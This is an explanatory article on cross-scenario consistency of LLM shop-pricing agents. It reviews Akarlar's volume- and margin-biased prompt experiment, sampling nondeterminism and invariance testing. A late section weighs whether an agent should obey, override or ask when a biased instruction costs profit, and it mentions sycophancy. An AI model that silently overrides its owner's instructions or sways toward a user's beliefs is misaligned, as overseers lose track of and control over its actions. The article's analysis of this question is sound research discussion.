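# Testing whether an AI agent's performance depends on how its instructions are worded: neutral, volume-biased and margin-biased prompts

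## What does it mean to test an agent across differently worded instructions?

A cross-scenario test measures how much an AI agent's results depend on the wording of its instructions. The tester gives one agent the same job several times, changes only the instructions, and compares the results. Some versions differ only in phrasing, while others favor one business aim, such as selling more units or earning more on each unit. An agent whose results barely change between versions has high cross-scenario consistency, the opposite of scenario-dependence.

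Here, an agent is a language model that takes a series of actions toward a goal, often with tools, and sees the result of each action. The model itself only produces text. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that the surrounding software turns this text into behaviour by repeatedly reading the model's output as an action, carrying it out, adding the result to the model's input and calling the model again. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares testing a language model to examining an engine, and testing an agent to examining the whole car under various driving conditions.

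Researchers now commonly run these tests in simulated shops. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), the agent has 18 tools, including one that changes the prices on a shelf and another that enrols a store in a promotion at a discount of 5% to 50%. Every tool call uses part of a 600-minute working day. *MerchantBench* (2026) puts models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 in charge of an online store for 365 simulated days.

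### A shop-pricing agent

From here on, the example is a much smaller shop, modeled on the simulator Akarlar built for *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025). Each week the agent sets a price and an advertising budget. The simulator calculates how many customers buy, the agent sees the figures, and the next week begins. After 52 weeks the tester adds up the results.

Volume is the number of units sold. Unit margin is the price minus what one unit costs the shop. Multiplying the two gives the week's profit before other expenses. If a unit costs $50 and the shop sells 1,000 units at $55, it makes $5 on each, or $5,000 in total. If it sells only 400 units at $80, it makes $30 on each, or $12,000 in total. Akarlar's shop also pays $3,000 a week in overhead, plus whatever it spends on advertising. With an advertising budget of $1,000, its profit for the week is $1,000 at the lower price and $8,000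 at the higher one.

So the week with the higher volume is the worse week. Volume is even more misleading when the price is below cost. At $48 the shop loses $2 on every sale, so selling more increases its losses. Margin can mislead too, since a price of $500 gives a very high margin but may attract no buyers. In *RetailBench* (2026), a larger simulation, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest sales volume of the selected language-model runs, but GPT-5.5 finished with the highest net worth.

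One week's price also affects later weeks through customer trust. In Akarlar's simulator, trust is a number that starts at 0.7. Advertising and price cuts raise it, steep price rises lower it, and demand rises and falls with it. A price of $80 can therefore bring in more profit this week but less over the year. At $80 the shop makes $30 a unit, so it needs 167 sales to beat the $5,000 it would make by selling 1,000 units at $55. If lost trust cuts sales at $80 from 400 to below 167, and $55 would still have brought in 1,000 buyers, the lower price would have been more profitable. An agent that looks only at last week's profit will be late to notice this.

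### How a prompt steers an agent

The prompt is the written instructions and context that the model receives. For an agent this covers a good deal more than the opening instruction: the list of tools is in it, and so are the results of earlier actions. The model splits all of this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and then writes its output one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the whole prompt goes into that computation. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

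pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, which controls how strongly the highest score dominates. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy case in which a customer-service agent has four possible next moves, each treated as a single token.

| Next move | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | At T = 1 | At T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
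| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask a question | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

A different prompt produces different scores, even though the model hasn't changed. Suppose another instruction raised the score for escalating from 1.35 to 2.5 and left the other scores the same. At a temperature of 1, looking up the order and escalating would then be equally likely, at about 44% each. In the shop, a phrase such as "premium brand" can shift probability toward higher prices in the same way. Because the instruction stays in the prompt all year, even a slight shift can affect each of the year's 52 decisions.

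Through this mechanism, even features of a prompt that carry no meaning can affect a model's output, and researchers documented this from about 2023. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capitalization, spacing and the separator between a label and its text. In the most extreme case, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model of the time, differed by 76 percentage points between two equivalent formats on one task. The average gap over more than 50 tasks and several models was about 10 points, and the median for GPT-3.5 was 6.4.

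Part of the early concern about prompt wording came from how answers were scored. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, showed that rigid scoring often marked correct answers wrong because they were in an unexpected format. They gave the model Gemma-2 a multiple-choice science test using 12 different prompt templates. The standard deviation of its accuracy across the templates was 0.28 under rigid scoring, but 0.005 when another language model judged the answers. Some sensitivity remains even with better scoring, though. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, tested four models and found that a single template was rarely the best or the worst for every example, so a phrasing that helped with one question could hurt with another.

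### Why the same prompt gives different results

An agent's results vary from run to run even when its instructions are worded the same way, so a change in results after rewording does not by itself show that the wording caused it. This variation has several causes.

One is sampling, in which the software usually draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. In the toy case above, at a temperature of 1, the agent looks up the order in roughly 64 runs out of 100 and does something else in the other 36. Lowering the temperature makes the top choice more likely, and at a temperature of zero the software always picks the token with the highest score.

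The environment can also vary between runs. A live database may hold different entries an hour later, a web page may have changed, or a tool may time out. A simulated shop can also include randomness, for instance in how many customers turn up. The agent then receives different information in, say, the second week of two otherwise identical runs, and its prompts differ from that point on.

The last cause lies in the hardware and software that serve the model, and it surprises people because it persists at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from Thinking Machines, traces it to rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server processes requests from many users together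 in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. Other users' traffic can therefore change the last digits of the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. This usually makes no difference, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the model picks.

In the article's experiment, a model received the same request, for a text about the physicist Richard Feynman, 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and 8 with "New York City". Replacing the routines that depended on batch size made all 1,000 texts identical. This fix slows the server down, and ordinary services do not promise it. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still describes the effect as a practical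 problem for anyone who assumes that a fixed prompt yields a fixed output. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that reasoning models do not let users set the temperature, so many users cannot choose temperature zero anyway.

A changed token in an agent's output may lead to a different action, which produces a different result and so affects the next action, whereas in a chat it may only change the phrasing. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation in coding agents by running each agent ten times on the same 500 software problems, for a total of 60,000 runs. An agent's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the attempt. At temperature zero, one agent solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the problems. Paired runs often diverged within the first few percent of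 their tokens.

Those agents used fairly modest open-weight models, but later evidence is no more reassuring. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (October 2026), 42% of agent configurations finished their task in some runs but not in others. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), an early test of shop agents, even the strongest model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, managed its business well in some runs and failed spectacularly in others.

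### The scenarios and the comparison

A scenario is one version of the instructions under which the agent does the task. Here are four for the shop.

| Scenario | Sample instruction |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Earn as much profit as you can over the year while keeping customers' trust. |
| Neutral, reworded | Keep customers' trust, and within that make the year's profit as large as possible. |
| Volume-biased | We want market share. Earn profit by selling as many units as you can. |
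| Margin-biased | We are a premium brand. Earn profit by making more on every unit. |

The neutral instruction states the whole goal and favours no way of reaching it. The reworded version keeps the same goal, facts and permitted means. The two biased instructions also set profit as the goal, but one pushes the agent toward volume and the other toward margin. A manager could easily write either in good faith, believing that growth or a premium image brings in profit.

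The tester runs the same agent several times under each scenario, keeping the model, tools, simulated customers, starting price and starting trust the same. The tester then scores every run on the same measures, such as the year's profit and the final level of trust, whatever the instruction emphasised. If the scores are close across scenarios, the agent has high cross-scenario consistency, a term from Akarlar's October 2025 pricing experiment. If they are far apart, the agent's success depends on how someone phrased the request. Whether that counts as a fault depends on whether the new phrasing also changed the goal.

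Scoring every scenario by the same measure matters because an agent scored on units sold in the volume scenario and on profit per unit in the margin scenario could get top marks in both while the shop went bankrupt. Repeated runs matter because of the variation described above. If two runs of the neutral scenario end the year $40,000 apart, a $30,000 gap between single runs of the neutral and volume scenarios is no evidence that the wording had any effect.

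Two related properties are easy to confuse with this one. The first is repeatability, which means getting the same result under identical instructions. Mohammadi and colleagues and Rabanser and colleagues both call it "consistency". The second is fault tolerance, the ability to cope when a tool fails or data arrives in an unexpected form. Rabanser and colleagues test how agents handle failures by breaking tool calls with a probability of 20%.

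An agent can be repeatable and handle tool failures well, yet still be highly scenario-dependent. For example, it might charge $55 every week under the volume instruction and $80 every week under the margin instruction, and retry whenever a tool times out. In the first week alone, the choice between those two prices makes a difference of $7,000.

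## What did the volume-and-margin pricing experiment do and find?

Akarlar, an independent researcher, ran three versions of a pricing agent through a simulated year under each of three instructions: neutral, volume-biased and margin-biased. A language model acting alone earned $1.34 million with the neutral instruction, lost $99,000 with the volume-biased instruction and earned $1.62 million with the margin-biased instruction. Chimera, a version with two added components, earned at least $1.52 million with every instruction.

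Akarlar released these results on 27 October 2025 and concluded from them that an agent's reliability depends on the components around the model, not on prompt engineering (changing only the wording of the prompt). The volume-biased instruction very probably caused the loss, but this broader conclusion has much weaker support, mainly because Chimera's prompt was also worded differently.

### The simulated market

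The simulator multiplies a base demand of 800 units by four factors to get each week's sales:

Q = 800 × f(price) × f(trust) × f(advertising) × f(season)

Demand has a price elasticity of 1.2, so a 1% higher price cuts sales by about 1.2%. Advertising has diminishing returns, so the first few hundred dollars raise demand far more than the last few hundred. The season raises or lowers demand by up to 20%. Demand roughly triples as trust goes from 0.4 to 0.8.

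Advertising raises trust, and so does a price cut of more than 5%, which raises it by 3%. A price rise of more than 10% lowers trust by 2%, and trust also decays a little every week. Pricing affects trust only when the price changes, so a shop that has reached $150 and stays there loses no more trust through its pricing than a shop that stays at $60.

### The three systems

All three systems used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, at a temperature of 0.9. In the LLM-only system, the software directly applied the price and advertising budget the model chose.

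LLM+Guardian adds a constraint checker, the Guardian, which is ordinary program code that tests each proposed action against fixed rules and corrects it if it breaks one. The rules require a margin of at least 15%, which makes the lowest permitted price about $59, and they cap the price at $150. They also limit a week's price change to a 40% cut or a 50% rise, and advertising to $5,000 a week. If the price is $70 and the model proposes halving it, the Guardian first reduces the cut to 40%, which gives $42, and then raises the price to the $59 floor.

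Akarlar also wrote these rules in TLA+, a mathematical language for describing how a system may behave. A checking program explored 174 million states, covering four possible price changes and six advertising budgets over 52 weeks, and found no violations. This is good evidence that the rules keep prices and advertising within their limits, but the check doesn't test whether the shop will do well, since an agent could charge $59 every week and still pass.

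Chimera keeps the checker and adds a consequence predictor, a separate model that estimates what a proposed action will lead to. Each week goes as follows:

1. The language model looks at the state of the shop and proposes three different actions.
2. It submits each one to the checker and replaces any that break a rule.
3. It submits the rest to the predictor, which returns the expected change in profit and in trust, with a confidence score for each.
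4. It chooses one action, and the software carries it out.

The predictor estimates this quantity:

τ(a, s) = E[Y | do(a), s] − E[Y | do(a₀), s]

Here s is the current state of the shop, a is the proposed action, a₀ is changing nothing, and Y is the resulting change in profit or trust. The "do" means the estimate is of what happens when the agent itself makes the change. Past data alone can mislead. If a shop always raises its prices before Christmas, its records will show high prices and high sales together, although the high prices did not cause the sales. Akarlar built the predictor by training a causal forest, a statistical model that combines many decision trees, on 25,000 simulated episodes. The forest was retrained every ten weeks during a run.

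Chimera also weighs trust against money, using a setting called the trust multiplier. In one sample prediction, an action adds $2,840 in profit and lowers trust by 0.012. If a full point of trust is worth $50,000, the lost trust counts as $600 and the action looks attractive. At $300,000 a point, it counts as $3,600, more than the profit, and the action looks bad. So part of Chimera's goal is a program setting that doesn't change when the manager's instruction does.

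### The instructions

The neutral instruction was "Maximize long-term sustainable profit while maintaining brand trust." The volume-biased one described a strategy of growing market share and continued: "Maximize profit through aggressive volume expansion." The margin-biased one stressed unit economics and continued: "Maximize profit through premium pricing and margin expansion."

All three instructions make profit the goal, but only the neutral one mentions trust. An LLM-only agent that gave up trust under the margin-biased instruction was therefore neglecting something it hadn't been told to protect. Whether an agent should protect unstated goals such as trust is a separate question.

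Chimera's prompt was structured differently. In every scenario, its objective was to maximize "long-term sustainable profit AND brand trust", and the volume or margin emphasis appeared below that as "Organizational Context". The prompt also set out the weekly procedure described above and instructed the model to choose the action that best balanced profit and trust.

### The results

| System | Instruction | Year's profit | Final trust | Rule violations |
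|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-only | Neutral | $1.34M | 0.65 | 8.7% |
| LLM-only | Volume-biased | −$99K | 0.74 | 82.7% |
| LLM-only | Margin-biased | $1.62M | 0.47 | 11.5% |
| LLM+Guardian | Neutral | $1.69M | 0.68 | 0% |
| LLM+Guardian | Volume-biased | $658K | 0.72 | 0% |
| LLM+Guardian | Margin-biased | $1.69M | 0.63 | 0% |
| Chimera | Neutral | $1.89M | 0.77 | 0% |
| Chimera | Volume-biased | $1.52M | 0.71 | 0% |
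| Chimera | Margin-biased | $1.96M | 0.78 | 0% |

Even under the neutral instruction, the LLM-only agent changed its prices abruptly and had five weeks without a profit. Its weekly profit averaged $25,749, with a standard deviation of $10,437. Chimera kept its price mostly between $105 and $125, and its weekly profit averaged $36,308, with a standard deviation of $5,875.

Under the volume-biased instruction, the LLM-only agent cut its price to around the unit cost of $50 and lost $99,090 over the year. That loss was smaller than the $156,000 overhead, so the agent took in somewhat more than its goods cost, but too little to cover overhead and advertising.

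The Guardian turned that loss into a profit of $658,000, but that was only 39% of what the same system earned under the neutral instruction. The model kept proposing deep discounts, and the Guardian kept raising the prices to the lowest it allowed. A price floor can stop a shop from selling at a loss, but it doesn't help the shop find a good price.

Given the margin-biased instruction, the LLM-only agent did the opposite. It raised its price to $150 early in the year and, by Akarlar's account, held it there while demand fell by half and trust dropped. Akarlar calls this "a death spiral masked by year-one accounting profits". But the run ended after 52 weeks, so it did not test whether a second year would have gone badly.

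If the simulator's published trust rules match its code, price swings reduced trust more than the high price itself did. If the agent had raised its price once, held it there and never advertised, trust would have fallen 2% from the price rise and about 0.1 from a year of weekly decay, ending near 0.6. To bring trust down to 0.47, the agent would have needed a dozen or more price rises of over 10%. It could only have made that many while staying below $150 by repeatedly lowering the price in between.

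Chimera largely avoided both problems. Akarlar attributes this to the predictor. Under the volume-biased instruction, the predictor forecast that extreme discounts would sell many units at a loss, and the model moved back toward a balance between volume and margin. Under the margin-biased instruction, it forecast that the trust lost at prices above $125 would outweigh the added margin, so the model built trust first and raised prices gradually.

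### Why the margin-biased instruction raised profit

The LLM-only agent earned $280,000 (21%) more under the margin-biased instruction than under the neutral one. A likely reason is that the most profitable price in this market is very high, so an instruction to charge premium prices helped profit.

Suppose the elasticity stays at 1.2 whatever the price. Sales are then proportional to p^(−1.2), where p is the price, and the week's profit before overhead and advertising is proportional to (p − 50) × p^(−1.2). This reaches its maximum where

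p = 50 × 1.2 / (1.2 − 1) = 300.

The most profitable price for a single week, ignoring any later effect on trust, would be $300, which is six times the unit cost and twice the Guardian's ceiling. The table below shows how profit changes along this curve if the shop sells its base demand of 800 units at $100, with trust, advertising and season held fixed.

| Price | Units sold | Profit before overhead and advertising |
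|---|---|---|
| $50 | 1,838 | $0 |
| $59 | 1,507 | $13,600 |
| $100 | 800 | $40,000 |
| $125 | 612 | $45,900 |
| $150 | 492 | $49,200 |
| $300 | 214 | $53,500 |

The curve is steep near cost and almost flat at the top. Cutting the price from $100 to $59 costs the shop $26,400 a week, while raising it to $150 brings in an extra $9,200. Following the volume-biased instruction could therefore lose the shop much more than following the margin-biased one could gain, because the first favored prices toward the steep end of the curve and the second favored prices toward the peak.

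The reported runs are fairly consistent with this. In further runs, Akarlar gave Chimera the neutral instruction and varied the trust multiplier. The most profitable of these runs kept prices between $145 and $150 and averaged $42,608 a week, while trust rose to 0.835. On the curve above, a shop charging $150 would make about $46,200 a week after overhead and before advertising. The real demand function may fall faster at extreme prices than constant elasticity implies, which would put the peak below $300. Still, the run is strong evidence that prices close to the ceiling were profitable and that trust could rise at those prices.

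Each of the three systems earned at least as much under the margin-biased instruction as under the neutral one, and less under the volume-biased one. The difference between the LLM-only agent's best and worst years therefore partly reflects how good the advice in its instructions was.

### How strong is the evidence?

Each of the nine results comes from a single run. A fixed random seed gave every system the same simulated market, but it did not fix GPT-4o's choices, which would differ in a second run because the temperature was 0.9. Akarlar acknowledges this limitation and leaves repeated runs and confidence intervals to future work.

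The runs with different trust multipliers give a rough idea of how much chance might matter. All five used the same neutral instruction.

| Trust multiplier | Year's profit | Final trust |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $2.22M | 0.835 |
| $100,000 | $2.11M | 0.815 |
| $150,000 | $1.97M | 0.769 |
| $200,000 | $2.05M | 0.819 |
| $300,000 | $2.08M | 0.846 |

The middle multiplier setting produced the least trust and the least profit. Raising the multiplier from $150,000 to $300,000 increased trust and added $115,000 in profit, whereas a higher value should have reduced profit if only the multiplier affected the results. Chance is the most likely explanation for the difference, which suggests that two runs of the same system can easily end with profits $100,000 apart.

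By that measure, the drops under the volume-biased instruction, $1.44 million for the LLM-only agent and about $1 million for LLM+Guardian, are far too large to be due to chance. The LLM-only agent's $280,000 gain under the margin-biased instruction is less certain, although the demand curve gives an independent reason to believe it. The $70,000 difference between Chimera's neutral and margin-biased runs could easily be noise.

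A bigger problem is that Chimera differed from the LLM-only agent in its prompt wording as well as its components. Its steadiness under the volume-biased instruction might have come from the predictor, or from a prompt that kept the balanced goal and mentioned volume only as background. Running the LLM-only agent with Chimera's statement of the goal, and Chimera with the bare volume-biased instruction, would have helped to separate these explanations, but Akarlar reports neither run.

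The existing results suggest that wording could account for much of the difference. Under the volume-biased instruction, Chimera finished $1.62 million ahead of the LLM-only agent. Giving the LLM-only agent the neutral instruction, with no new components, improved its result by $1.44 million, or 89% of that gap. The comparison is inexact because Chimera's prompt still contained the volume emphasis as context.

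The comparison between LLM-only and LLM+Guardian is cleaner because both received the same biased instructions. The checker was worth about $757,000 under the volume-biased instruction and about $70,000 under the margin-biased one. The experiment's best-supported claim about components is that a price floor prevents disastrous discounting.

Chimera also had the advantage of a predictor trained on 25,000 simulated episodes, while the language model in the other two systems had no such data. Some of Chimera's lead may just reflect this prior knowledge of the market. The comparison would have been fairer if the other systems had received a summary of past sales at different prices. A real shop would have far less data to train on, and Akarlar concedes that the predictions may get worse when market conditions differ from those in training.

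### The claim that a better prompt could not have helped

Akarlar argues that no prompt could have fixed the LLM-only agent, because a language model cannot reliably check constraints or work out what would happen if it acted differently. Akarlar considers one alternative, a prompt that makes the model write out its profit calculations step by step, but dismisses it as a form of symbolic reasoning, and as fragile because the model might skip a step.

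Whatever it is called, such a prompt would change only the wording, so its success would count in favor of prompt engineering. The worry about skipped steps is reasonable but untested, since none of the reported runs used a prompt of this kind, or even one with an added sentence forbidding prices below $59. The LLM-only agent was tested with only two changes in wording, the volume and margin biases, and one of them raised its profit by 21%, which weakens the claim that wording cannot improve results.

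All nine runs also used GPT-4o, so they don't show how the much stronger models of 2026 would handle the volume-biased instruction. Akarlar doubted that better models alone would remove the need for a checker and a predictor, but left the question to later experiments.

### Conflicting figures

Several of the published details contradict one another:

- **Chimera's instruction.** One passage has Chimera receiving the same volume-focused prompt as the other systems. The description of its design gives it a balanced goal with the bias as context. The conclusion has it receiving identical neutral instructions throughout. If the conclusion is right, Chimera never faced a biased instruction, and the $440,000 difference between its volume and margin runs is pure run-to-run variation.
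- **Final trust.** For the LLM-only agent under the margin-biased instruction, the main results give 0.47, while the introduction and a later chart give 0.36. The lower figure is also below 0.4, the stated minimum for trust in the simulator. Under the volume-biased instruction, the same agent ends at either 0.74 or 1.000.
- **Weeks at a loss.** The LLM-only agent supposedly proposed prices below cost 43 times under the volume-biased instruction, yet only 12 weeks ended at or below zero profit. A sale below cost always loses money in this shop, and the LLM-only system carried out every proposal, so both counts cannot be right. The 43 may be weeks in which the price broke the 15% margin rule.
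- **Chimera's lead.** The discussion puts Chimera's profit 130% to 198% above that of unaided language models. The main results give a lead of 41% under the neutral instruction and 21% under the margin-biased one.
- **The rules of the market.** A printed equation has trust rising whenever the price holds steady, which conflicts with the weekly decay described in the text. The stated starting price is $10, a fifth of the unit cost, and is probably a misprint.

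The profit figures for the individual runs are consistent with one another apart from rounding, so they are safer to use than the trust figures. The most serious problem is the uncertainty about Chimera's instruction, because the claim that Chimera resists biased wording holds only if its instruction contained such wording.

No independent replication appears to have been published, although the code is open. The other available benchmark comes from the same project, six weeks earlier. *Show HN* (aytuakarlar, 2025), which announced version 1.2 of Chimera on 12 September 2025, reported a profit of $2 million, 43% ahead of the nearest rival, with a perfect trust score of 1.000. In the October experiment, Chimera's lead over LLM+Guardian was 12% under the neutral instruction, 16% under the margin-biased one and about 130% under the volume-biased one, and its final trust score was at most 0.78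 in all three runs. The September announcement also listed a new feature that adapted the agent's priorities to its "mission goal". By October, the main selling point was that Chimera performed well regardless of the bias in its instructions.

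## When should an agent's behaviour change with its instructions?

An agent's results should stay the same when someone only rephrases its instructions, and should change when its goal or the facts change. Akarlar's experiment tests the difficult case, where the instruction keeps profit as the goal but pushes the agent toward one way of earning it. An agent that loses money under such an instruction may have misunderstood its owner or followed the instruction exactly.

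### Four kinds of change

| Change | Example for the shop | What a good agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | The neutral instruction with its two halves swapped | Ends the year with about the same profit and trust |
| Lean toward a means | "Maximize profit through volume" | Disputed |
| Replaced goal | "Revenue is the only metric this year" | Pursues revenue, even if profit falls |
| Changed facts | A memo reports that the shop lost money last month | Finds out why, and changes its prices if they were the cause |

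The same action can be right after one of these changes and wrong after another. On the demand curve calculated for Akarlar's shop, a price of $125 brings in about $76,500 a week in revenue and $45,900 in profit before overhead and advertising. A price of $50 brings in about $91,900 in revenue but no profit. Cutting the price to $50 is therefore right if the owner has made revenue the only goal, but wrong if the owner wants profit and thinks higher volume is the way to get it.

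An agent needs to do some interpretation of new facts. If the loss reported in the memo came from selling below cost, prices should rise, but if it came from a burst pipe in the warehouse, they should probably stay where they are. The loss doesn't change what the agent is allowed to do in either case, so it doesn't justify breaking a price limit or misleading customers.

### Invariance tests and directional tests

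Software testers already distinguish input changes that should affect the output from those that should not. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) presented a testing method called CheckList in *Beyond Accuracy* that covers both. An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not affect the output. A directional test changes the input in a way that should move the output in a certain direction, or at least not in the opposite one.

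They tried both on programs that rate how positive a text is, using tweets sent to airlines. Swapping one place name for another shouldn't affect the rating, but Google's commercial program failed this test 20.8% of the time. Adding a phrase such as "You are lame" shouldn't make the rating more positive, but the rating rose noticeably in 34.6% of cases.

Both tests come from metamorphic testing, which *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Chen. It compares the outputs of related runs, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct output for any of them. This suits pricing because nobody knows the best price in a real shop. A tester can still expect the agent to earn similar profits when the same goal is phrased in two ways, and not to cut its price when unit cost rises.

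With an agent, the tester also has to decide which part of its behaviour should stay the same. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) compares end states, so if two task descriptions should lead to the same booked meeting, the agent may take different steps and write different messages on the way. For the shop, the equivalent end state is the year's profit and final trust, and weekly prices can differ.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the distinction a mathematical form. Let f be the model, x the input and g a change to the input. An invariance requires

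f(g(x)) = f(x),

while an equivariance requires

f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)),

where g′ is the matching change to the output. Rewording calls for the first. Replaced goals and changed facts call for something like the second, although a directional test is looser, since it fixes which way the output should move and not exactly how far.

A prompt that favours one way of reaching a goal is hard to classify because it combines a belief with a request. "Maximize profit through volume" implies that volume brings profit, which may be false, and also asks the agent to pursue volume. Pres and colleagues treat sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its answers toward the user's beliefs, as a failure of invariance. By that standard, the owner's belief about volume shouldn't lead the agent to act against the sales figures. But the owner is entitled to make the request, so ignoring it completely would be odd.

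A sensible test of a lean is therefore a directional test with a limit. Under a volume lean, sales should rise somewhat, and profit should stay within, say, 15% of its level under the neutral instruction. Suppose the agent charges $125 under the neutral instruction. Cutting the price to $100 sells 31% more units for 13% less profit, which passes. Cutting it to $59 sells almost two and a half times as many units but loses 70% of the profit, which fails. The 15% is arbitrary, but choosing a figure makes the tester state how much profit the owner's preference is worth.

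### Is a drop in profit the agent's fault?

Akarlar's test has no such limit. It counts any difference between scenarios against the agent, and the reasoning behind that runs roughly as follows:

1. The owner's true goal is the same in every scenario.
2. The score measures that goal.
3. An agent should serve the owner's goal even when the instruction recommends a poor way of reaching it.
4. So if an agent's score drops under a biased instruction, the agent is at fault.

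The volume-biased prompt may change the agent's goal. Akarlar reads volume as a means to profit, and the stated aim is indeed profit through volume. But the prompt opens with "Our strategy prioritizes market share growth", so a reader could fairly conclude that this owner wants market share and hopes profit will follow. Firms sometimes accept a year of losses to take customers from a rival, and Akarlar concedes that the 15% margin rule might be relaxed during a "market share battle".

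In the simulator such a campaign could hardly pay off, because customers won in March bring no extra sales in June except through trust. But the volume instruction didn't mention this, and an agent thinking of a real shop might reasonably have assumed that winning customers would increase later sales. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) concludes from earlier experiments that a prompt both states a task and influences which task the model infers. An agent may therefore infer different goals from two scenarios that the tester meant to have the same goal.

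Even the neutral instruction leaves part of the goal open, because it asks for both profit and trust without specifying how to trade one against the other. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) shows how much models can differ when a prompt leaves such a tradeoff open. In one test, 16 models assigned workers to tasks over 30 periods with two conflicting goals: maximize the company's revenue and minimize differences in pay. Equal pay cost the company roughly 30% of its possible revenue, and the prompt gave no guidance on how to weigh the two goals. On a scale from 0 (all equality) to 1 (all revenue), Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 0.69 and the other 15 models scored below 0.35, all based on defensible readings of the same prompt.

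**Does the score measure the goal?** Whether the LLM-only agent did worse under the margin-biased prompt depends on how its results are scored. It made $280,000 more than in its neutral run but ended with trust 0.18 lower, which Akarlar counts as a failure. Yet even at the highest trust multiplier that Akarlar gave Chimera, the lost trust was worth only $54,000, so at that rate the margin-biased year was clearly better.

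The verdict reverses over a longer period because demand in this market rises steeply with trust. At the same price, a shop with the margin-biased run's final trust of 0.47 would sell about 40% less than one with the neutral run's 0.65. It could lose about $600,000 in a second year unless it rebuilt that trust. One year's profit is a poor measure of a goal that includes "long-term sustainable profit", so the tester has to choose a time horizon or put a monetary value on trust before calling either run a failure.

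One objection is that the owner asked for aggressive volume expansion and got it, so the owner is responsible for the loss. This has some merit, because an owner's advice can contain real information about the customers, as the advice to charge premium prices did here. Akarlar's consistency measure still penalizes the agent for the resulting gain as much as it would for a loss of the same size.

But advice should matter less as results come in. In the first week, an agent with no sales history has little else to go on. By week 40 of the volume-biased run, the LLM-only agent had lost more than $50,000. It kept losing money, although it saw the figures every week and was still instructed to maximise profit. The instruction didn't mention discounts. The agent could have pursued volume through advertising and customer trust, but it chose discounts, which destroyed the margin. If volume was only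 a means to profit, this was a fault, even if the agent was following the advice.

### Obey, override or ask

Suppose the agent notices in week five that the volume instruction is costing the shop its profit. It can keep following the instruction, depart from it, or report the conflict and ask the owner what to do.

The case for obeying is that the owner is in charge and may know things the agent doesn't, such as a rival's plan to leave the market. The agent's forecasts may also be wrong. Obedience also makes mistakes easy to trace and correct, because an owner who dislikes the falling prices can change the instruction and expect the agent to follow it.

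Overriding an instruction makes most sense when following it would defeat its stated purpose. An owner who asked for profit through volume, and is getting volume without profit, would probably want the agent to stop pursuing volume. According to Akarlar, Chimera overrode its volume instruction for this reason. But an agent can misjudge the purpose. If the firm really wanted market share, the agent would have cancelled its strategy, and unless the agent reported the change, the managers would think the strategy was still being followed.

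How confident an agent should be before it obeys an extreme lean depends on how much profit it would lose by obeying. On the same demand curve, cutting the price from $125 to $59 sells 895 more units a week but reduces profit by $32,300, or about $36 for each extra sale. If the agent thinks there is a one in five chance that the owner values market share for its own sake, obeying is worthwhile on average only if such an owner would pay about $180 for each extra sale, three times the $59 price. Few owners would, so an agent that has to decide without asking the owner should keep the higher price.

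The agent can usually ask the owner instead of choosing alone. It could explain that a price of $59 would sell 895 more units a week but lose about $36 in profit for each extra unit, and ask whether the owner wants that. The answer would settle whether volume is a goal in itself or a means to profit. In a shop that sets its price once a week, waiting a day for the answer does almost no harm, and the agent can keep the current price in the meantime.

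An agent that asks about every ambiguous phrase saves its owner little work, and some decisions can't wait. A reasonable policy is to follow mildly biased instructions without asking, ask when the expected loss is large, and openly depart from the instruction if no answer comes in time. Akarlar mentions, as a future improvement, passing decisions to a human when the predictor is unreliable. But the experiment had no owner to answer, so an agent could earn no credit for asking. Testing this behaviour requires a person or program to play the owner.

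### An agent that never changes and one that always does

An agent that charged $110 every week, spent the same modest sum on advertising, and ignored its instructions would have perfect cross-scenario consistency. It would probably also make a good profit, since Chimera mostly kept its price near that level in its neutral run. A program a few lines long might therefore come close to the top of Akarlar's results for both profit and consistency.

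No owner should want this agent. If the unit cost rose to $115, it would still charge $110 and lose $5 on every sale. It would also charge $110 if the owner wanted to clear the warehouse by the end of the month or had decided to favour revenue this year. Changing the goal or the cost just once would expose the problem, but a test made up only of rewordings and prompts that lean towards volume or margin never would.

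An agent of the opposite kind would follow any bias in its instructions as far as the wording allows. If told to expand volume aggressively, it would cut its price to cost or below, and if told to charge premium prices, it would charge as much as it could. Its profits would vary greatly between scenarios, so it would score as fragile. But an owner who understood the market could get excellent results from it, and it would switch to a new goal as soon as someone asked.

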